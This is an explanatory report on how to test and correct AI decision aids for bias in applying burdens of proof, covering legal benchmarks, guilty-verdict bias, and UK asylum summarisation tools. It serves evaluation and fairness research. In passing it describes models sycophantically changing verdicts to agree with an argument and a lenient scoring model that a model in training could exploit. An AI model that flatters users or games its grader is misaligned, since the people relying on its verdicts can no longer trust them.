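| Clear for the lender | A week after the supposed repayment, he texts her that he still owes the money | The lender wins, whoever has the burden |
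| In balance | Both give consistent accounts and nobody else was there | Whoever has the burden loses |
| Thin | He writes "I repaid" and she writes "he didn't", and neither adds anything | Whoever has the burden loses, and the aid reports that the file is thin |
| Matched pair | Two balanced files, except that in one a neighbour saw her count the cash | With the burden on the borrower, he wins only in the file with the neighbour |
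| Irrelevant change | Two files that differ only in the parties' names or the order of the statements | The same result in both |

The tester then turns each of the first four types into a burden-swap pair by running the file twice and changing one sentence of the instructions between runs. In one run, the borrower must prove on the balance of probabilities that he repaid, and in the other, the lender must prove to the same standard that the borrower didn't. Nothing else should change, including any hints about how to treat the parties.

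Presumptions need their own set of test cases. In the table below, the borrower starts with the burden of persuasion and the rest of the evidence is balanced. The columns give the results for Thayer's and Morgan's kinds of presumption.

| What the file contains | The presumption ends on rebuttal | The presumption moves the burden of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| There was never an IOU | Lender wins | Lender wins |
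| She gave the IOU back and offers no explanation | Borrower wins | Borrower wins |
| She gave it back, and her lawyer suggests another reason without evidence | Borrower wins | Borrower wins |
| She gave it back, and testifies that he had promised a bank transfer | Lender wins | Borrower wins |

The row with the lawyer checks whether an aid drops a presumption as soon as anyone objects to it. Only the last row shows which kind of presumption the aid is applying, so without such files, an aid applying the wrong kind would pass the test.

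It is best to write new files, or at least to alter old ones heavily, because models may have seen published test questions during training, as Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) warn in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*. GPT-4, for example, could solve most problems on a programming contest site from before its training data ended, but not the later ones. A model given the facts of the Fijian sugar case might likewise remember who won. Kapoor and colleagues also note that small changes to a prompt can alter the answers considerably, so the tester should try several wordings of each burden and run each one more than once.

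Auerbach and Sobel observe that model cases may not resemble the ones officials get, and that people who handle model cases correctly may behave differently at work. The same could be true of a decision aid tested on invented files. Testing it on real files too, with the outcome removed and the evidence reviewed by experts, would help to show whether the results carry over to real cases.

### How experts should agree that a file is balanced

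Suppose one lawyer reads a file and thinks the borrower probably repaid, while another thinks he probably didn't. Neither thinks the file is balanced, and each would name the same winner whoever had the burden. It would be unfair to mark an aid wrong for doing the same, so the file shouldn't count as balanced just because the lawyers' views cancel out.

A sounder procedure is to have three lawyers read the file separately, without knowing who has the burden. Each decides whether repayment is more likely than not, less likely than not, or impossible to tell. The file counts as balanced only if all three say they can't tell. They then say who would win if each side had the burden, which would reveal a lawyer who had misunderstood the rule.

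Many projects settle disagreements by bringing in another expert. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, two annotators disagreed on 339 of 1,015 passages from French judgments, and a third decided those, siding with the same colleague 73.5% of the time. Using a third reader makes sense when every passage needs a yes or a no. But when the evidence in a file is evenly balanced, it would turn real doubt into a confident label that depends on who the third reader was. Testers should set such files aside and report their results separately.

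Requiring three lawyers to agree will rule out many files, so the tester has to write far more than the test needs. Even a file that all three call balanced may lean slightly. On the balance of probabilities, an aid that puts the chance of repayment at 52% is entitled to find for the borrower whichever side bears the burden. To check whether the evidence explains that finding, the tester can write a mirror image of the file, in which the strengths and weaknesses of each side's evidence are swapped. A lean that comes from the evidence should then favour the lender. If the borrower wins again, the aid is probably biased towards borrowers.

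The standard of proof also affects which files belong in this group. If guilt is 70% likely, neither side has proved its case beyond reasonable doubt, so whichever side had the burden would lose. Under the criminal standard, the evidence can therefore favor one side quite strongly while the outcome still depends on who has the burden, and experts should find it easier to agree on which files belong.

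### How CAIL-MC was built

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built CAIL-MC, a large test along some of these lines for Chinese criminal law. In each question, a model reads a charge and the facts of a case, and decides whether the facts establish the charge.

The main part has 11,478 matched pairs covering 261 charges. The researchers started from a public collection of criminal cases and kept 20,055 that had an identifiable charge and complete enough facts. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removed wording that revealed the outcome and looked for a single change that would defeat the charge. The change could negate an element of the offence, add a justification such as self-defence, or show that the accused wasn't responsible because of age, mental illness or an unavoidable mistake about the law. Negating an element is usually easiest, so the researchers had the model try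 the other options first to keep most of the pairs from being of that kind.

In an invented example, a man breaks another man's arm in a bar. The altered version adds that the other man was swinging a bottle at the first man's head at the time, and keeps everything else the same as far as possible. The attack has to be under way when the first man strikes, because a later attack couldn't justify the blow. If he also hit a second person, the change has to justify that blow too, or the charge might still stand. The new text must not contain phrases such as "not guilty".

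Eight master's students in criminal law reviewed the 12,564 pairs that remained after automated checks. Two students independently judged whether to keep each pair, and they agreed in 88% of cases. A law professor decided the other 1,492. In all, the reviewers discarded 1,086 pairs.

These pairs test whether a model notices a decisive fact, which isn't quite the same as giving the accused the benefit of the doubt. In the bar example, there is no doubt about the bottle, so the man would be acquitted even if he had to prove self-defence himself.

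The second part of CAIL-MC comes closer to a test of doubt. The researchers took 270 cases from two other collections and had GPT-5.6 Sol help to prepare four versions of each:

| Version | What it contains | Does it establish the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All the facts that support the charge | Yes |
| Partial but sufficient | Less detail, but support for every necessary element | Yes |
| Partial and insufficient | Some relevant facts, but no support for at least one necessary element | No |
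| Allegation only | One sentence naming the charge | No |

In a theft case, for example, the sufficient version might omit the colour of the stolen bicycle, while the insufficient one omits everything that shows the accused took it. The instructions require the two partial versions to be about the same length, so that a model can't succeed just by treating short texts as weak cases. They also forbid adding anything that suggests innocence, because the insufficient version has to fail for lack of evidence.

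This part of the test was useful because one model trained on the matched pairs did almost perfectly on new pairs but accepted nearly every unsupported charge here.

### Measuring errors in both directions

Wang and colleagues report two error rates. The false-guilty rate (FGR) is how often the model finds the charge established when the text doesn't establish it. The false not-guilty rate (FNR) is how often the model finds the charge not established when the text does establish it. A model that acquits everybody has an FGR of zero and an FNR of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

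A third measure, pairwise safe repair, is for judging attempts to correct a model. It starts from the pairs in which the original model found guilt in both versions, and so got the altered one wrong:

pairwise safe repair = pairs in which the corrected model now acquits in the altered version and still convicts in the original one ÷ all the pairs in which the uncorrected model convicted in both

Suppose there are 100 such pairs. After the correction, the model acquits in 85 of the altered versions and still convicts in 90 of the originals. Pairwise safe repair would be 75% if the 10 lost convictions were all in pairs where the altered version was fixed, and 85% if they were all in pairs where it wasn't. The measure leaves out pairs that the original model got right, so a correction could introduce errors in those pairs without lowering the score. FGR and FNR would show those errors.

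The researchers also have a good way to check whether a correction merely makes a model more reluctant to convict. They take the uncorrected model and lower its guilt score by the same amount in every case, until this fixes as large a share of the wrongful guilty verdicts as the correction does. Then they count how many rightful guilty verdicts each approach loses. If the correction loses just as many as the uniform shift, it hasn't taught the model anything about the evidence.

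Wang and colleagues say the second part of CAIL-MC tests whether the supplied text contains enough facts to support the charge, "not evidence credibility or a judicial standard of proof". The models read statements of fact and never have to decide whether a witness is lying. No file has two believable people contradicting each other, as the borrower and lender do. The prosecution has the burden in every case, so there are no burden-swap pairs to detect a model that is simply biased against convicting.

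Real acquittals could fill part of the gap. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) groups a set of them by the court's reason for acquitting, and one group consists mostly of cases with insufficient evidence. A tester could use those cases to see how a model handles actual doubt, but would have to check the descriptions for hints of the verdict.

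### Scoring an invented test

In an invented example, a tester has 200 civil files, of which 60 clearly favour the claimant, 60 clearly favour the respondent, and 80 are balanced. The aid judges each file twice, once with the burden on the claimant and once with it on the respondent, which makes 400 verdicts.

An aid that follows the likelier story gives the same verdict in both runs, because the evidence doesn't change. On each balanced file, it picks a side for some reason other than the burden, so it is right under one burden and wrong under the other. It still gets 320 of the 400 verdicts right, or 80%. An aid that follows the rule changes its verdict on all 80 balanced files and on none of the clear ones.

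Suppose the aid under test changes its verdict on 72 of the 80, and that in each of these the side with the burden loses both times. The score is 72/80, or 90%. The score depends on the direction of the change because an aid that tossed a coin for every verdict would also change on about 40 of the 80, but on about half of those the side with the burden would win both times. Because 80 files are only a sample, the true rate could differ from 90%. The Wilson method, a common formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, gives a 95% interval of about 81% to 95%. With 320 balanced files and the same score, the interval would narrow to about 86% to 93%.

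That calculation treats the files as independent. If the tester made the 80 files by changing names and amounts in 20 basic stories, an aid that fails on one version of a story may fail on all of them, and the real uncertainty is larger.

The tester should also check the clear files. Suppose the aid changes its verdict on 3 of the 120. In two of them, a claimant with a strong case loses when she has the burden, perhaps because the aid applies a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities. In the third, a claimant with a weak case wins when the respondent has the burden.

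By contrast, an aid with a blanket lean towards respondents finds for the respondent, whoever has the burden, in every balanced file and in 9 of the 60 files that clearly favour the claimant. The table shows how many verdicts each aid gets right.

| Aid | Clear for claimant (of 120) | Clear against her (of 120) | Balanced, burden on claimant (of 80) | Balanced, burden on respondent (of 80) | Total (of 400) |
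|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 120 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| Follows the likelier story | 120 | 120 | 40 | 40 | 320 |
| Changes on 72 of 80 | 118 | 119 | 77 | 75 | 389 |
| Leans towards respondents | 102 | 120 | 80 | 0 | 302 |

If the tester had put the burden only on the claimant, as in most real civil claims, the leaning aid would have got 191 of 200 verdicts right, against 195 for the aid that changes on 72. It would have got every balanced file right, although it gets them all wrong when the burden is on the respondent.

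A milder lean shows up in the balanced files on which an aid doesn't change its verdict. The aid that changes its verdict on 72 has eight of these. The respondent wins five and the claimant three, a split that could easily be chance. If the respondent had won all eight, the tester should suspect a lean, because an aid with no preference would give all eight to the same side less than 1% of the time.

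## Correcting a model that favours one side

When a decision aid favours one side in testing, the designer has to correct it without making it favour the other. Most published attempts concern criminal cases, where systems that predict judgments tend to predict too many convictions.

### Why these systems lean towards guilt

Such systems usually read the statement of facts in a written judgment. By the time a case reaches court, investigators have found enough to suspect the accused, and the statement of facts tends to follow the prosecution's account. Jeong and Lee point out in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* that a model trained on these texts learns from the prosecution's version even when the court acquitted.

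Acquittals are also rare in the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Guilt* that the Chinese case collections researchers used for this work contained only guilty verdicts. They tested DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model whose training included 27,000 examples of judgment prediction. It correctly judged 61% of the cases that should end in conviction and none of those that should end in acquittal.

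Models without that training can favour the same side. Wang and colleagues, who built the CAIL-MC test, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B texts that said only that the defendant was accused of a named crime. The model classified the charge as established in 93.8% of them, compared with 97.7% when it was given all the facts.

Yet the models in the mock-jury experiments convicted in only about a fifth of their responses. They had read a trial transcript with jury instructions, whereas a statement of facts describes the crime as something that happened, so anyone who believed every sentence would convict. Some of the lean toward conviction may therefore come from how the file is written, and a designer whose aid reads police summaries should expect it.

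### Training on invented acquittals

An obvious remedy is to supply the missing acquittals. Zhang and colleagues made them by altering convictions, following a theory of criminal law that courts in Germany, Japan and elsewhere use. The theory has three stages, each with its own question:

1. Elements of the offence: did the accused do what the law defines as this crime?
2. Unlawfulness: did he have a justification, such as self-defence?
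3. Culpability: can the law hold him responsible, given his age and mental state?

The accused is guilty only if the act meets the definition of the crime, nothing justifies it, and the accused can be held responsible. A language model created acquittals by changing the facts of cases so that one of these conditions failed. In one case, the crime of illegal felling required at least 10 cubic metres of timber, so the model changed the amount to 3. In others it added an attacker, so that the accused acted in self-defence, or made the accused mentally ill. Five legal annotators checked samples of the results over five rounds. The training set had 1,120 cases, half of them acquittals.

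Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned two existing models, training them further on this smaller set. On new cases from the same collection, fine-tuning raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy from about 30% to 87%. Asking it the three questions in turn, without fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 51%. The fine-tuned model scored 68% and 56% on two other collections altered in the same way.

Jeong and Lee repeated the method with a newer Qwen model and tested it on real cases. Their Korean dataset has 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions, all from trial courts. They found the acquittals by searching for phrases such as "lack of proof", and a police investigator checked the legal ground assigned to each.

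| Test cases | False-guilty rate (FGR) | False not-guilty rate (FNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented acquittals, same collection as the training cases | 9.29% | 27.14% |
| Invented acquittals, another Chinese collection | 47.60% | 2.40% |
| Real Korean acquittals | 82.93% | 50.12% |

On the Korean cases, the model convicted 83% of the defendants the courts had acquitted but only 50% of those the courts had convicted, so it was less accurate overall than a coin toss.

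Jeong and Lee blame the invented acquittals, which contain obvious signs of innocence that a model can learn to detect. In one, a man chokes his wife until she stops reacting, supposedly to keep her from jumping off a building, and then locks her in the room. In a real Korean case, a passenger gets out of a car, kicks the door and punches the driver. The driver grapples with him, they fall, and the passenger's head hits the ground. A reader has to infer self-defence from the order of events, because the text doesn't state it.

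The change of country and language may explain some of the failure on Korean cases. But the FGR had already risen fivefold between two collections of Chinese cases.

### Adding a defence lawyer

Jeong and Lee's own remedy, OBJECTION, needs no training. One language model plays both a judge and a defence lawyer, and works through the same three stages. At each stage, the judge gives a provisional answer. The lawyer then writes the strongest defence on that stage's question alone, quoting the file, or answers "No Objection". The judge reads the defence and decides again. The system stops and acquits as soon as one stage goes in the accused's favour. For the first stage, it also extracts who did what to whom, and with what state of mind.

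In one real case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came back with a knife and stabbed the accused, causing minor wounds. Someone took the knife away. The accused pinned the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, calling the police twice. The man died. At the second stage, the judge provisionally found that the danger had ended when the man lost the knife. The lawyer pointed to the statement that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill, and to the two calls to the police. The judge then accepted self-defence.

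The table gives the results on the Korean dataset. The comparison is with the same three stages and extraction but no lawyer.

| Model | FGR without lawyer | FGR with lawyer | FNR without lawyer | FNR with lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.49% | 16.69% | 9.99% | 31.29% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.19% | 29.89% | 1.16% | 36.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.73% | 46.39% | 45.08% | 19.05% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.75% | 61.95% | Not reported | Not reported |
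| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.71% | 58.46% | Not reported | Not reported |

With Qwen, adding a defence lawyer prevented about 1,440 wrongful convictions and caused 275 wrongful acquittals, which is an improvement for anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is the worse mistake. But with Llama it produced more convictions, both rightful and wrongful, and with GPT-4.1-mini the FGR hardly changed. So a designer can't assume that adding a defence lawyer will help the defence.

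It is also doubtful that the lawyer makes the model weigh the evidence better. In a test on the second Chinese collection, removing the lawyer from the full system raised the FGR from 23.2% to 38.8% but cut the FNR from 21.6% to 2.0%. Half of the defendants were guilty, so the system made slightly fewer mistakes overall without the lawyer. On the first collection, however, the lawyer reduced both kinds of error. Jeong and Lee call the lawyer "a counterweight rather than a reasoning enhancer". When they added it to the model already fine-tuned on invented acquittals, the model acquitted 99.6% of guilty defendants.

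Many of the wrongful acquittals did not result from doubt. Qwen wrongly acquitted 404 of the Korean defendants, 370 of them at the first stage. In about 68% of those 370, every element of the crime was satisfied according to the judge's reasoning, but its answer was "NO". If the same error occurs with innocent defendants, it also accounts for some of the fall in the FGR.

The FGR fell to about 17% for acquittals where the offence was not established, about 17% for those based on a justification, and 13% for those where the accused was not responsible. Jeong and Lee take this as evidence that the method works for every kind of acquittal, but a general shift towards acquittal could produce much the same results. Many first-stage acquittals were based on insufficient evidence, and a text that mostly sets out the charge may not contain the court's reason for doubting a witness.

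### How much depends on the advocate

OBJECTION relies on a good defence being able to change the judge's decision. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis measured how persuadable models are. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge, each reading the facts and one argument per side. If the choice of advocate made no difference, each advocate would win half of its contests.

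On average, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to just over 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% of trials for the most consistent judge and 58% for the least consistent.

Some of this is appropriate, because a judge should respond to good arguments. An advocate that had seen the arguments from the real appeal also did slightly better than the same model without them, so legal content probably had some effect. But these were questions of law on which either answer was defensible, and the evidence was the same whoever argued. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that the more persuadable a decision-maker is, the greater the advantage for people who can afford the best advocates. An asylum applicant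 without a lawyer would be at a disadvantage.

Suttle and Lillis also ran a one-sided version that closely resembles OBJECTION. The model first decided a case without arguments, then saw its own decision together with an argument for the other side.

| Judge | Share of decisions it changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6–11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55–66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78–84% |

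Across different settings for how long it reasons, Claude Sonnet changed its answer in only 11–18% of trials when the prompt contained the argument but not its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which comes from training models to be helpful. A defence lawyer might therefore overturn most of one model's convictions and almost none of another's, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. That would fit the uneven results in the Korean cases.

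In a civil case, the designer must also choose which side gets the advocate. If only the borrower has one, the aid helps him prove repayment, even though the law puts that burden on him. Giving each side an advocate is fairer, but then the order of the arguments and the skill with which they are made affect the result.

### Fine-tuning on matched pairs

CAIL-MC's matched pairs should be better training material than separate invented acquittals, because only the decisive fact differs within each pair. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the correct verdicts for 9,181 pairs. The fine-tuned model was 98.87% accurate on new pairs.

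They then tested the fine-tuned model on the part of CAIL-MC that removes evidence instead of changing a fact. Accuracy fell from 85% on one collection of cases and 63% on the other to about 50% on both, with FGRs of 94% and 97%, so the fine-tuning made the problem worse.

The way the pairs were built suggests why. In nearly two thirds of them, the altered version adds a fact that excuses the accused, such as self-defence or mental illness. In the rest, it generally replaces a fact with a contrary one. The model therefore got little or no practice with charges that fail only for lack of evidence. It could score almost perfectly by convicting unless something in the text favoured the accused, which reverses the burden of proof.

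Raising the threshold for conviction doesn't correct a model that favours the prosecution. Wang and colleagues rewrote 1,150 cases at three levels of detail, and the fine-tuned model was on average more confident of guilt when it read the bare accusation than when it read all the facts. When they raised its threshold until it convicted on only 12.5% of bare accusations, it convicted on only 18.7% of the complete files.

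### Editing a model while protecting correct convictions

Wang and colleagues' alternative, PROSE, makes one targeted change to the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. At the end, the model has a score for "charge established" and another for "not established". The difference is the verdict margin, and the model convicts if it is above zero. PROSE works as follows:

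1. Take the training pairs that the model already judges correctly. In one middle layer, subtract the numbers for the guilty version from those for the altered version. The average difference is a direction that leads towards "not established".
2. Take the pairs in which the model convicts in both versions. For each, adapt the direction to the case and blend it with the one that lowers this case's margin fastest.
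3. Weaken the part of the direction that would also lower the margin in correct convictions.
4. Search for a small push in that direction that brings the margin just below zero. If no push within a set limit does so, leave the case out.
5. Find a single change to the layer's weights that reproduces these pushes and has as little effect as possible on cases the model already gets right.

The fifth step minimises this sum:

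average of |ΔW·k − t|² over the cases to repair + ω × average of |ΔW·k|² over the cases to protect + μ × |ΔW|²

Here ΔW is the change to the weights, k is what the layer receives when the model reads a case, and t is the push from step 4. A larger ω gives more protection, and μ keeps the change small. PROSE uses three groups of protected cases, each with its own ω. The sum has an exact solution, so PROSE needs no long training run. It runs the procedure once for each of the three legal stages, which took 1.1 hours on one graphics card for Qwen. Afterwards the model runs as usual, without extra calls to a lawyer or critic.

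The correction needs the protective terms in step 5. Without them, the other model tested, GLM-4-9B, acquitted in almost every altered case but kept only 2.9% of the matching convictions. Too much protection also undermines the correction. When Wang and colleagues removed the whole overlap in step 3, the share of Qwen's wrongful convictions they could repair dropped from 71–83% to 10–20%. Much of what corrects Qwen's wrongful convictions also weakens its rightful ones.

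On new matched pairs, the edited Qwen had an FGR of 8.4% and an FNR of 8.6%. It got both versions right in 76% of the pairs in which it had originally convicted both times. For GLM, the figure was 62%.

PROSE also did better than a blanket shift in guilt scores. When both were set to fix the same share of wrongful convictions, PROSE lost 8.5% of Qwen's correct convictions and the shift lost 17.5%. For GLM, the losses were 7.1% and 24.3%. The rewritten cases show the difference too, and the table gives the share of texts in which each version of Qwen found the charge established.

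| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accusation only | Some of the facts | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 93.8% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Blanket shift | 0.2% | 34.8% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuned on matched pairs | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| PROSE | 10.3% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

PROSE and the blanket shift both reject most bare accusations and accept most complete files. The shift rejects almost every bare accusation, but it also rejects about 31% of the complete files, compared with about 14% for PROSE.

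Much of the edit's effect is nevertheless a general shift away from convicting. In the pairs it was meant to repair, Qwen's margin for conviction typically fell by 0.51 in the altered version, where it should fall, and by 0.47 in the guilty version.

### What a lower false-guilty rate can hide

Wang and colleagues also ran the defence lawyer on their evidence-removal test. These are Qwen3-8B's results on the larger of the two collections, which has 800 texts, half with enough evidence to convict.

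| Correction | FGR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.00% | 3.25% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning on matched pairs | 96.50% | 1.50% | 51.0% |
| Defence lawyer (OBJECTION) | 20.50% | 32.75% | 73.4% |
| PROSE | 49.50% | 13.75% | 68.4% |

Measured by the FGR alone, PROSE removed about a fifth of the wrongful convictions, but extra wrongful acquittals offset most of that gain, and accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. (On the smaller collection it rose from about 56% to 70%.) Even after the edit, the model convicted in half of the cases that lacked essential evidence. The defence lawyer did better on both the FGR and accuracy, but it acquitted a third of the people whose guilt the text supported.

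A falling FGR can mean that a model has become better at detecting gaps in the evidence. It can also come from a general shift towards acquittal, a learned response to words like "self-defence", or verdicts that contradict the model's own reasoning. To tell these causes apart, a tester needs the FNR, case files that create doubt in ways the training files did not, and a blanket shift towards acquittal for comparison.

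All these corrections were tried on fairly small or inexpensive models. The strongest in the tests of wrongful conviction were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, so the results don't show how far the best models of late 2026 lean towards a guilty verdict. Suttle and Lillis tested stronger models, but on questions of law that have no agreed answer.

### Rewarding the right steps

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, each one is scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the verdict, a correct verdict gets full credit even when the reasoning behind it is faulty. Several recent projects also score the reasoning steps.

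In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles whose answers are true, false or unknown. The model must write one passage arguing that the statement is true, one arguing that it is false, and one arguing that the information is insufficient. A proof checker tests the first two. Each passage earns its own reward, which affects only that part of the text. The answers "true", "false" and "unknown" correspond closely to "proved", "disproved" and "unproven", and a model that must always argue for "unknown" should be less likely to overlook it.

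The measured benefit of the rewards was small. Turning the puzzles into formal logic raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 80.7% to 90.0%. Training with a reward for the whole answer then brought it to 92.7%, but training with random rewards gave 91.9%. Separate rewards for each passage gave 93.7%, and the complete system, which also repairs failed proofs, reached 96.5%. When Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" passages, accuracy fell to 72.8%, so it matters which passage gets which reward. However, a proof checker cannot establish whether a neighbour is telling the truth, and Chen and colleagues had no proof to check for "unknown".

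In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) turned about 24,000 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees of issues, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. In an insurance claim, for example, the main issue might divide into whether the death was sudden, whether it was accidental and whether it had an external cause. Another language model scores a model's answer on its final order, the issues it covers and its conclusions on them.

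Reinforcement learning with these scores made models right more often about the issues they discussed, but they discussed fewer issues. That is a serious drawback for burdens of proof, since a presumption has no effect if the model overlooks the returned IOU. Giving the model relevant legal sources to consult improved both coverage and correctness. Lee and colleagues also found that the scoring model was more lenient than lawyers and accepted similar legal concepts in place of the correct ones, which a model in training could learn to exploit.

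*Unilaw-R1* (2025) likewise uses a language model to score answers for logical consistency, legal validity and agreement with the expected outcome. If the expected outcomes come from a collection with no acquittals, rewarding agreement with them could strengthen the lean towards guilt. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a stricter scorer for a different task, translating legal rules into formal code. A proof checker would score the translations, using tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples. This could help produce the short program that applies a burden of proof, but not the findings it takes as input.

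### Training with reasons

Training on reasons may carry over to new situations better than training on test-like cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of reducing misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test, but separate audits showed no gain. Qwen showed a similar pattern after fine-tuning on matched pairs.

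Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas was less direct but worked better, reducing the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

These experiments were about conduct, not the law of evidence, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the approach takes little work to try. A designer could include examples in which the aid explains to a new official why a person who pays in cash should ask for a receipt, or why refugees can rarely bring documents. A model that has learned only which side wins cannot apply such reasons to an unfamiliar file.

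### A proposed training set for civil and asylum rules

None of these projects trained a model on civil burdens of proof or the benefit of the doubt in asylum claims. Nobody has tested the following proposal for doing so.

For loans, the designer could write 400 stories and make four versions of each: one that clearly favours the borrower, one that clearly favours the lender, and two in which the evidence is balanced. Each version appears twice, once with the burden on each side, which gives 3,200 examples. Each side wins exactly half of them, so the model gains nothing by leaning towards borrowers or lenders. A model that sides with whoever the evidence favours, and guesses when it is balanced, would be right 75% of the time, as would a model that treats every fact as unproven. To do better, a model has to use both the evidence and the rule about who bears the burden.

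The balanced versions should create doubt in several ways. The designer might delete the neighbour's statement about the envelope, add a second neighbour who contradicts it, or add a record showing that the neighbour was abroad that evening. If every balanced file lacked a witness, the model could learn to count witnesses.

The asylum examples need more variety because the rule has more conditions. In each row of the table, one likely shortcut would give the wrong answer for the schoolteacher who says that police held and beat him.

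| Version of the file | Right result | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|
| He has no papers but meets all four EU conditions | Accept that police held him, then assess the risk | No papers means no proof |
| He has the police release slip in his room and won't hand it over or say why | A condition fails, so the official may ask for more evidence | Missing papers never matter |
| He applied eight months late because he was in hospital, and is otherwise credible | Accept that police held him | Late applicants are dishonest |
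| He meets all four conditions, but strong evidence shows that the danger has passed | Accept that police held him, but find no well-founded fear | A credible victim always gets asylum |
| He meets all four conditions, but the evidence on whether he supported the party is a tie | Accept his statement under the EU rule, if the benefit of the doubt is a separate rule; find it unproven under the British one | The same file always gets the same answer |

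The model's answer should give its finding on each fact before it names the winner, with separate rewards for the findings and the winner. Lawyers would supply the correct findings. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, could then check whether the winner follows from the finding and the burden. The reward for findings has to be substantial, or the model could call every fact unproven and still earn the full reward for applying the burden correctly. A further reward for listing every issue in the file would guard against the loss of coverage that Lee and colleagues saw.

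The designer should keep some kinds of doubt out of the training set. For example, they might train the model on missing documents and contradictory witnesses, and save badly translated interviews and unreliable country reports for the final test. If the corrected model does well only on the kinds it was trained on, it has probably just learned what those files look like. For the loan files, the designer should also compare the corrected model with a blanket shift, this time counting wins for borrowers instead of convictions.

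## Using a decision aid in a live caseload

A burden rule can fail in a live caseload even when a person makes every decision, because the official may apply the rule correctly to a summary that leaves out part of the evidence. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has given its officials two tools built on a language model, and one of them writes such summaries.

### Two tools for asylum officials

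The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers typed questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. All asylum officials got access to the search tool in July 2025 and to the summariser in April 2026.

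Neither tool proposes an outcome. In April 2026 an MP asked how the department kept faulty summaries away from officials. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister, Alex Norris, replied that the summariser is only an aid and that officials must read all the evidence before they decide. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who told WIRED in October that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims."

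### What the pilots and later checks measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small trials between May and December 2024. Officials using the summariser spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript than a comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion with and without each tool, so the Home Office concluded that the tools had not affected quality. The evaluation doesn't give the size of that sample.

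It also can't show what a bad summary does to a decision. Specialists read every summary before the officials did, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. In the live caseload, most summaries reach officials without that check. Even with the worst ones gone, 23% of the officials surveyed were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. (Only 26 people answered, so 23% is six of them.)

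Home Office specialists later checked 203 summaries from live cases, between April and July 2026, and 22% failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which reports figures from the full Open Rights Group report. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. A second review looked at 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of those failed again, or 15% of the original sample.

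The pilot and the later check used different criteria, so their results don't show that the error rate has more than doubled since the pilot. In the pilot, specialists removed a summary if it was inaccurate or had information missing. In the later check, a summary failed if it was not useful for getting to know the case or scored 2 or below for factual consistency. The marking form also has a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but Illingworth points out that a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. An assessor might still call a summary with a serious gap "not useful", but the 22% failure rate could easily exclude summaries with omissions, which are the errors that matter most for the benefit of the doubt.

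Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage, which is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases, has little effect on how precisely the failure rate can be estimated. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 17% to 28%, and it would be almost the same if there were 7,000 summaries instead of 70,000. But the sample is too small to compare nationalities or types of claim, and checking it doesn't help the people whose faulty summaries nobody checked.

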